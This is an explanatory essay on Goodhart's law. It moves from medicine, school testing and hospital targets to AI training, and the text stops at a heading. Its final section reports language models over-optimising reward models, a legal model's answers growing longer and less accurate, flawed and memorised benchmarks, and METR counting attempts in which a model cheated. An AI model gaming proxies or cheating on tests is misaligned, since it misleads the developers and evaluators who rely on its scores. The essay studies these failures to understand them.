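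Randomising works best when it leaves no practical way to raise the score except pursuing the goal. Drilling worked on Koretz's vocabulary test because the 40 words stayed the same. If the examiner draws 40 new words from the list of 20,000 each time and keeps them secret, learning the 18 words the student missed will raise the expected score by only 0.036 points. To gain one point on average, the student has to learn 500 more words. Reading comprehension is much harder to sample randomly because nobody can list everything it involves.

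Manheim also advises designers to imagine, before they introduce a measure, how people might game it. In Hanoi, this might have helped officials foresee the rat farms. But closing every loophole can leave people too little freedom to do the job well. A school that counts hours in the classroom gives teachers a reason to cut lesson planning. If it then requires a fixed number of planning hours too, teachers can no longer divide their time according to what their pupils need. Manheim concludes that it is sometimes better not to measure at all.

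### How much pressure is enough?

Another option is to keep the measure but pursue it less hard. Manheim suggests rewarding salespeople for reaching a set number of sales rather than for every extra sale, so they have less reason to pester customers. But a limit can also backfire. Regulators capped the hours that airline crews may work, and airlines then scheduled them as close to the cap as possible. Manheim warns that some crews may now be more overworked than before anyone counted their hours.

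*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a mathematical argument, called Goldilocks' law, for limited selection pressure. A decision-maker starts with a default behaviour and weighs the proxy score of each new plan against a penalty for departing from that default. A number *λ* sets how much the score counts, so a higher *λ* means more selection pressure.

Suppose the decision-maker's default is to pick one of 1,000 plans at random. 500 plans achieve nothing and score 0, and 499 are worth 1 and score 1. The last plan exploits a flaw in the proxy, so it scores 2 but does 10 units of harm. Under the paper's penalty, the chance of picking each plan is proportional to *e*^(*λ* × its score).

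| Selection pressure *λ* | Chance of the harmful plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 9.7% | −0.08 |
| 10 | 97.8% | −9.8 |

Moderate pressure mostly steers the decision-maker away from useless plans, but strong pressure leads them to the harmful one. According to the theorem, some combination of proxy and pressure improves on the default on average, however little a designer can communicate about the goal. The only requirement is that some of the default plans may turn out better than others. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a proxy already in use has a safe level of pressure or show how to find that level, and someone who doesn't know about the harmful plan can't draw up the table.

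Caution also loses some value. At the best setting in the table, the average value is 0.74, although 499 of the plans are worth 1. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that a system could avoid some of this loss if it kept learning what people want while it worked, for example by asking them about results it was unsure of. The paper leaves open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

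### Hiring people who care about what goes unmeasured

The remedies so far change the measure or how hard people pursue it. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, instead consider changing who does the job. In their model, a manager divides a company's resources between profits, which are easy to measure, and social or environmental impact, which is not. The manager knows more than the board about how productive each use will be. A bonus for profits makes her act on that knowledge but also leads her to put too much into profits. A bonus for impact would mainly improve the impact figures.

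They recommend appointing a manager who cares more about impact than the board does. Suppose the board wants resources split equally between profits and impact on average, and the profit bonus usually moves a manager 20 percentage points towards profits. A manager who shares the board's preferences puts 70 percent into profits, while one who would put in only 30 percent without a bonus ends up at 50. She still responds to good opportunities. If profits look twice as productive as usual, the same bonus moves her another 20 points towards profits.

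The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that when parts of a job are hard to measure, employers should keep bonuses weak or give the measurable tasks to someone else. A chief executive is responsible for everything, so the job can't be split. Chaigneau and colleagues show that the company can keep a strong bonus if it chooses the right person, and that a manager who cares more about impact should receive a stronger bonus for profits. This may explain why some companies with a social mission still pay their executives mainly for financial results, although a company that is insincere about its mission would do the same.

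Too strong a preference for impact also destroys value. A manager who would put nothing into profits without a bonus would put in only 20 percent with one. The board therefore has to judge how much candidates care about impact, and candidates have a reason to exaggerate. The preference also has to last. If Nguyen is right that people gradually adopt the measures they work under, a manager who cared about impact when she was hired may care mostly about profits after ten years of bonuses.

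## What do measured cases in medicine, schools and hospitals show?

Measured cases range from heart drugs that improved a proxy measure but killed patients to hospital targets that shortened waits with little sign of harm elsewhere. To tell how much of an improvement is real, researchers need a second measure that nobody had a reason to push up. Suppose a class gains 10 points on a test used to set its teacher's bonus, but only 4 points on a similar test with no stakes. If the second test is a fair check, about 40 percent of the gain is real learning and the rest is specific to the first test.

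The famous bounty stories can't be checked this way. The cobra story is poorly documented. The historian Michael Vann found records of the Hanoi rat bounty in French colonial archives, but officials had no count of living rats, so nobody can say how much worse the bounty made the problem.

### Heart drugs that worked on the proxy

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress the beats, on the reasonable theory that this would prevent some of the deaths. The beats had become a surrogate endpoint, a proxy for an outcome that matters to patients. A portable monitor can count extra beats in a day, but detecting a difference in deaths takes hundreds of patients and many months.

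The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested the theory in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987. According to a recent review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The design summary in Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* adds that doctors first tried the drugs openly, and that only patients who responded went on to the main comparison. The researchers then randomly gave these patients either a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. So a drug had already improved the proxy in every patient in the drug group.

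The final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, cover an average of 10 months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

In the final count, 8.3 percent of patients in the drug group died, compared with 3.5 percent in the placebo group. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) called this difference in total deaths highly significant. It amounts to one extra death for about every 21 people treated, and a risk of death 2.4 times as high. The review of flecainide puts the risk at 2.5 times as high, which matches the interim count that led the trial's safety board to stop the two drugs in 1989.

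Suppressing the extra heartbeats did not make the heart any safer, an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The drugs must also have caused harm themselves, though the trial's investigators could not say how. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor watching treated patients for side effects would have had little warning.

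The researchers went on testing a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not. Among patients who continued for longer, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms on the drug and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This did not require anyone to game the measure. Doctors wanted their patients to live, and a patient's heart rhythm does not respond to incentives. Money may still have helped the proxy gain acceptance. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that this was a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which the drug industry's financial interests affected what doctors believed. If Holman is right, incentives affected the evidence for the proxy, not the patients'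 readings.

According to the flecainide review, doctors later made a different mistake by applying the trial's result to kinds of patients it had not studied, such as those with thickened heart muscle or stable coronary artery disease. The trial had enrolled an unusually high-risk group. Its result was a good reason to keep flecainide from similar patients, but it could not show how the drug affects everyone with a damaged heart.

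Blood pressure is a much better surrogate. Many large trials have confirmed that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. The record is mixed in cancer, where researchers often measure how long a tumour goes without growing. In 2015 Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published correlations between a cancer surrogate and survival, and rated 34 of them weak and only 15 strong. In 2018 Bruno Kovic and colleagues reviewed 38 randomised cancer trials and found no significant association between delaying the disease's progression and a better quality of life.

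Some of those weak correlations may understate what the drugs do. Patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their tumours start growing again, which narrows the difference in survival even if the drug works. But a doctor cannot tell from the tumour alone whether a new treatment will extend a patient's life.

### What a second test finds

A school district can check a rise in scores with an audit test, a different test of the same subject that nobody has prepared pupils for. Koretz and three colleagues reported a particularly clear example in 1991 from a large urban district. When the district switched to a new test, its third-graders' average maths score immediately fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years the average climbed back to its old level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and the pupils scored about half a school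 year lower than earlier pupils had when the district still used it.

Pupils did well on whichever test their teachers were used to and worse on the other. Almost none of the rise on the new test carried over to the old one. Anyone who saw only the official results would have concluded that the district had recovered from a bad year.

In a larger case, Kentucky rewarded and punished schools in the 1990s according to a new state test. Education Week reported in 1998 that teachers stood to earn millions of dollars in bonuses statewide if scores rose enough, and that failing schools could face outside intervention. In *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (RAND, 1998), Koretz and Sheila Barron examined the gains. They checked them mainly against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a small sample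 of pupils, with no consequences for them or their teachers.

Fourth-grade maths scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations on the state test between 1992 and 1996, but by only 0.17 on NAEP, a little over a quarter as much. In reading, fourth-graders' state scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation in two years, but their NAEP scores did not rise.

Part of the gap between the state test and NAEP may not be inflation, because Kentucky's teachers could have taught valuable material that NAEP hardly covers. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the state had modelled its test partly on NAEP.

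*Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports some later improvement in reading, with the US Department of Education concluding that Kentucky's fourth-graders really had done better in 1998 than in 1994. Critics had suspected that the state's average rose because schools kept more disabled pupils out of the sample. A researcher compared the missing pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test, and found the gain as large as first reported. That correction relies on the state test, the measure in doubt, but only to fill in for the missing pupils.

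The Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* points out that Kentucky's NAEP scores rose less than those of other states in most categories, and its scores on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s. The ACT is a poor check because pupils choose whether to take it, so the mix of test-takers can change. The comparison with other states is more damaging, because if states without bonuses improved more, even the real part of Kentucky's gain may owe little to its bonuses.

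Researchers found a similar pattern in Texas by accident. They had given their own tests to pupils in a few schools and noticed an odd relation between the results and the state's scores. They therefore compared the state test with NAEP across Texas in RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000), and found much larger gains on the state test.

These audits are good evidence that scores became inflated. They are weaker evidence for the claim Phelps disputes, that high stakes caused the inflation, because teachers may gradually fit their teaching to a familiar test even when little depends on the results. To isolate the effect of the stakes, researchers have to see what happens when the stakes change.

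### Cheating in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon required some pupils to meet a minimum standard before they could move up a grade. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, used these policies to study cheating by teachers and administrators, such as altering pupils' answer sheets.

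Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a class whose scores rose sharply in one year and then rose little or fell in the next, as would happen if the pupils had not learned the material. The second was an odd pattern of answers, such as half of a weak class giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions. Classes where no one cheated rarely show both signs. Jacob and Levitt estimated from more than 35,000 classrooms over seven years that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

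The true rate of cheating by teachers is probably higher than the rate Jacob and Levitt's method detected. When they tested the method by altering six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the change less than 60 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher, who had raised scores by the same amount, only 2 percent of the time.

In spring 2002 the city let them check their suspicions. A few weeks after the official test, more than 100 classes took another one under conditions that made cheating impossible. All the gains in this table are measured from the pupils' scores in spring 2001.

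| Type of class | Reading gain, official test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, official test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The most suspicious classes kept 44 percent of their reading gain and 64 percent of their maths gain. Even those percentages make the teachers look too good, because most pupils learn something in a year. The citywide average gain was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths, so these pupils had made roughly ordinary progress, and nearly all of their gain above that average was false. In the second group, teachers had apparently cheated to hide a bad year. The third group kept almost all of its gain, so a big jump in scores is not in itself a reason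 to suspect a teacher.

Teachers also cheated more when the stakes were higher. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, the two new policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 percent. Classes well above average, which had little to fear from either policy, showed no significant change. Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat.

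This cheating is plainly adversarial behaviour, but it accounts for little of the city's results. Jacob and Levitt detected cheating on any one test in only 1 to 2 percent of classes. If each of those classes had inflated its reading gain by 16 points, they would have added about 0.2 to 0.3 points to the city's average gain of 14.3. Cheating that the method missed would add more. Legal distortion may have mattered more. A separate study by Jacob found that younger pupils in Chicago made large gains on the test that counted after 1996, but not on a low-stakes state exam.

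### Real gains in mathematics

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 extended this kind of pressure to the whole United States by requiring every state to test pupils in reading and maths each year and to penalise schools that repeatedly fell short. Because the law applied everywhere at once, researchers had no unaffected states for comparison.

Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, addressed this problem by comparing states. About 30 states already had similar systems of their own, so the law changed much less there. If the pressure worked, scores in the other states should have risen above their earlier trend after 2002, and by more than in the states with older systems. Suppose scores in a newly affected state had been rising by 1 point a year and then rose by 2 points a year, while growth in a comparison state stayed at 1.5. The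 estimated effect of the law would be 1 extra point a year.

Dee and Jacob measured achievement with NAEP and found that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 7.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations. The share of fourth-graders who reached the basic level rose by 10 percentage points, from 64 percent. Allowing for chance alone, the gain in scores could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 points. The estimated effect on eighth-graders was about half as large, and the true effect might be zero.

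Changes in the economy could produce a similar pattern if they hit one group of states harder. To check for this, Dee and Jacob applied the same method to outcomes that the testing law should not affect, such as poverty rates and household income. In 40 such tests, they found one effect significant at the 5 percent level, while chance alone would produce about two.

The 0.23 measures how much children learned, not the share of states' reported gains that was real. Dee and Jacob did not compare it with gains on the states' own tests, so a state could have made this much real progress while reporting three times as much. The maths result is still strong evidence against the view that working for a score never helps children learn.

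It is less clear how the law helped. It led districts to spend an extra $570 per pupil, nearly 7 percent more, which federal money did not cover, so some of the gain may have come from the spending. Schools under this kind of pressure may also concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. In Chicago, Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found that pupils near the pass mark improved and the weakest did not. But Dee and Jacob found that, nationally, pupils at all levels gained in maths.

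They found no consistent effect on reading, although teachers moved time from science and social studies mainly into reading. This is possibly because comprehension depends on general knowledge, so having less science may have offset some of what pupils gained from extra reading practice. The data can't confirm this. Reading scores also fluctuated before 2002, which makes any effect harder to detect.

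Another study, which Dee and Jacob describe, found nearly the opposite. Randall Reback, Jonah Rockoff and Heather Schwartz compared elementary schools by how close they were to missing the law's requirements. In borderline schools, scores on low-stakes tests improved by up to 0.07 standard deviations in reading and science, with no clear gain in maths. All the schools were subject to the law, so the comparison measured the effect of being at immediate risk of missing its requirements, not the effect of the law itself. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the difference between maths and reading.

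### English hospitals and the four-hour target

English hospitals came under similar pressure at about the same time. From 2001 the government publicly rated each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals), largely on targets such as maximum waiting times. Managers of low-rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood compared this system of "targets and terror" to Soviet planning in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

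The official waiting-time figures improved sharply. In 2002, 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department, but between April and June 2004 only 5.3 percent did. By the end of March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had not adopted the English system, the shares waiting that long were 10, 16 and 22 percent respectively.

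Bevan and Hood also collected evidence of gaming. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and an inspection found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In some trusts, the number of recorded responses peaked at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, as if someone had recorded slightly late arrivals as on time. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and classing them as beds.

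The worst harm came when a hospital actually met its waiting-time target for new eye patients. It did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had systematically audited the figures. Their material allows a rough estimate for emergency departments. In surveys, the share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 percent in 2002/03 to 77 percent in 2004/05, a gain of 8 points. The official share rose from 77 percent in 2002 to 96 percent in 2004/05, a gain of 19 points. The gain in the patient surveys was therefore about two fifths of the official gain. The periods don't match exactly and people may misjudge how long they waited, so this estimate could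 be well off.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, made a more careful estimate of how targets affected waits for planned treatment. English hospitals had to eliminate waits of more than 18 months by March 2001, and the limit then fell in steps to six months by December 2005. Scotland kept a limit of 12 months until 2003 and did not threaten managers as England did. If waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed in parallel, any extra fall in England is the effect of the targets.

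Propper and colleagues estimate that the limit on waiting times shortened the average patient's wait by 13 days. The limit fell by a year, but it directly affected only the people who would have waited longest, and their waits fell by much more than the average. English hospitals also treated more patients from the waiting list. Propper and colleagues found no decline in emergency care or in the quality of treatment, which improved on some measures.

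Propper and colleagues did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were supposedly not ready for treatment, or remove them altogether, and their waits then stopped counting towards the target. They saw no sign that this harmed anyone's health. The targets were only one part of a larger reform programme in England, and Scotland was reorganising its own health service, so some of the 13 days may be due to other policies.

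The patients who lost their sight do not contradict these results. National averages can rule out widespread neglect of emergency patients and still miss 25 people at one hospital whose follow-up appointments came too late. The averages are better evidence of whether the targets helped patients on the whole, but a hospital manager deciding what to monitor next can learn more from the eye clinic.

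### A suspicious spike that may have saved lives

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for side effects of the four-hour emergency target. They distinguished effort substitution, in which staff neglect what isn't measured, from gaming, in which staff make measured performance look better than it is. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts in England, they found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of any of the side effects critics had predicted.

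The timing of departures looks more suspicious. The King's Fund, a British health charity, cites figures published in 2009 showing that 66 percent of patients who went from an emergency department to a hospital ward left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour deadline, compared with 21 percent of all emergency patients.

A spike in departures is harder to interpret than a spike in ambulance times. An ambulance that arrives after nine minutes is late whatever somebody writes in the log, but a patient recorded as leaving the emergency department at 3 hours 55 minutes may really have left then. The spike alone doesn't show why. Staff may have hurried to find a bed for someone who would otherwise have waited six hours, which was the purpose of the target. They may instead have sent the patient to an unsuitable ward to stop the clock, or left a patient who was ready after two hours waiting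 until the deadline was near.

Bevan had documented much of the gaming, but in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009) he answered "No" and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

The economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye later used the spike to estimate the target's effects. They worked out how many patients would have left at each time without the deadline, and compared that smooth pattern with the actual one. In a 2018 paper they estimated that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14 percent. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more patients to wards, which was expensive and, in the economists' view, distorted medical decisions. They attribute the fall in deaths to the shorter waits, not the extra admissions.

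The estimate depends on how accurate the reconstruction of the pattern without a deadline is, since nobody observed that pattern. But deaths are a much better check than waiting times, because a hospital can't prevent a death by rewriting the log or moving a trolley into the hallway.

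## Does the same failure appear in AI systems trained and judged by proxies?

Yes. Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by rewarding them for high scores on a proxy for good answers. If training goes on long enough, the scores often keep rising while the answers get worse.

Researchers can study this failure more closely in AI systems than in hospitals because they control the selection pressure. They can train the same model for longer and grade its answers at every stage, whereas nobody can rerun 2003 in the same English hospital with a stronger target each time. The result also doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the score, because training pushes the model towards higher scores even when the researchers know the score is imperfect.

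### Predicting what people will like

Having people judge every answer a language model writes during training would be too slow and expensive. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives any answer a score. In the usual set-up, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being the one a person prefers, and a two-point lead raises that to 88 percent. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

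*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this method to train models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion website. People preferred one trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only learned from examples. But when the researchers optimised summaries more and more strongly for an earlier reward model's scores, people liked the summaries more at first and then less. Eventually those scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

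One error in the scores involved summary length. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, but one of the project's reward models preferred it only 63 percent of the time.

The 2020 paper called the decline overfitting, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model does get better at earning high scores, but the scores no longer reflect what people want.

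### A model in place of the people

Measuring the decline precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated the scores of this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold score.

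They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the training changes the language model itself. Either way, the researchers measured how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original with a standard quantity called the KL divergence. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

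- best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The score starts at zero, *α* sets how fast it first rises, and *β* sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
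| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, picking from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from ten. The gold score would return to zero at *d* = 4, or about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers. It then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is a much stronger test than fitting a curve to existing data.

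Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, so over-optimisation was less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model larger did not make over-optimisation worse, and models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this kind of failure as a structural instability of proxy-based training "under scale". Gao and colleagues' results don't support a claim that general, although they tested only two sizes of language model.

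### Why the gold score falls

If the reward model's errors were like the luck in the wheat breeder's plots, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. Because it does fall, Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Heavy-tailed errors are a less likely cause, because Kwa and colleagues found signs of light tails in reward models.

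*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tested the extremal explanation more directly. It classed an answer as familiar if each successive piece of text was plausible given the reward model's training data. In three training runs, the reward model agreed with a gold model on 72 to 76 percent of comparisons involving familiar answers, but on only 58 to 62 percent of those involving unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. As training went on, the language model produced a growing share of unfamiliar answers.

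A reward model's average accuracy can be misleading. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that its accuracy among the best answers is what matters, since optimisation favours answers with high scores.

### Does the decline survive a better judge?

The gold model in these experiments is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up omits the gap between what people choose and what they really want. Their example is a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, in which case both scores would rise for the same bad answers.

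Most later studies also use another model as the judge. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization* reports a "human evaluation" in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made the judgments instead of humans. With ordinary training, the model beat its starting version in 50.8 percent of comparisons after 79 steps and in 46.8 percent after 158. The decline is only four percentage points, though the paper calls it severe.

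*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted the results for these methods. A simple quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for any exact formula.

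In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a newer kind of training, in which a cheap judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria such as "well-organized". They trained a model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger judge costing 20 times as much graded its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and fell to about 28 percent by step 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 to about 46 percent. A judge that was too harsh by a constant amount could not produce such a fall, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one whose errors changed with the answers could.

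Questions with known answers avoid this problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and measured both its proxy reward and its accuracy. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy presumably comes from questions the model avoided answering.

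The medical model ended a few points below its best score, while the legal model ended far below where it started. People judged the 2020 summaries, and the legal model was scored against known answers, so the decline can't be just an effect of one model grading another. How often such declines happen and how severe they are is much less certain.

### How far can developers safely go?

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for how the amount of human feedback affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the problem much like the wheat breeder's, as a choice among independent, normally distributed options with imperfect information about which is best. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the limit on KL divergence, the best possible improvement grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of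 log *M* and *K*.

More feedback therefore helps, but slowly. Under their upper bound, if every comparison is relevant to every question, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 38 percent. Optimising harder than the feedback supports adds nothing in theory and risks over-optimisation.

In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons and a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the square-root formula explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak scores for the smallest reward model. Log *M* without the square root explained 99.0 percent, and it fit that model's scores slightly better than the square-root formula when feedback was noisy. The experiments are good evidence that gains grow slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human judges to future work.

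Developers can also collect new feedback as the answers change. If they split the same total amount of optimisation into *k* rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain proportional to log *k*. The second round would add 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a larger reward model as the judge. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after three rounds. The best method pooled the feedback from every round and restarted from the original language model each time. A badly over-optimised model was hard to correct in later rounds, which is a problem for the approach Gao and colleagues had assumed, where each round continues from the last.

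Yang and colleagues tried randomisation, which Manheim recommends for human measures. At each training step they ignored a random part of the list of criteria, so no trick earned a reward every time. When they ignored about half the criteria, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5, but the peak was hardly higher.

These results qualify the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for reward models of different sizes, but only because they had a gold score to fit their formulas to. A developer with no independent check could not fit those formulas. Maier and colleagues also distinguish errors caused by limited data from errors in stating the objective. More comparisons can bring a reward model closer to what its human judges choose, but they will not help if those judges reward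 answers that only look right.

### What a coding benchmark measures

Developers also use proxies to judge finished models. A benchmark is a standard set of problems, and companies publish their models' scores for customers, investors and journalists, most of whom have never seen the problems. Surrogation is again a danger, because a reader who sees "80 percent" beside "software engineering" can easily take it to mean that a model can do 80 percent of a programmer's job.

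The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from public software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's own tests. The best models were scoring around 80 percent when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found material flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data.

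About 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, and OpenAI looked where bad tests were most likely to be, so the audit doesn't show that most of the benchmark is broken. Bad tests make scores too low, and remembered solutions make them too high. If no correct solution could pass the tests for those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent, and a model could score 90 percent only by knowing what the faulty tests required. Some of those tests probably do accept some correct solutions, so the real ceiling is less exact, but near the top a higher score may still reflect memory more than skill.

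Landgrebe and Smith also report that leading models scored about 23 percent on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro uses code that models were less likely to have seen, but its problems are also longer and harder, so the difference does not measure memorisation alone.

A score can mislead even when every problem is sound. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. According to a study that Landgrebe and Smith cite, some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. That result is subject to the optimizer's curse, because the version with the highest rating probably owes part of it to luck.

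These problems extend beyond a few well-known benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. Only about 16 percent of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

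Counting attempts in which the model cheated as failures gives the lowest figure, but this can understate the model's ability, since it may also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the highest figure, which measures the ability to pass METR's tests by any means. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the rest.

METR did not consider the figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Someone who quotes only one of the three numbers is choosing, perhaps unknowingly, what the test measures.

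### The progress is still real

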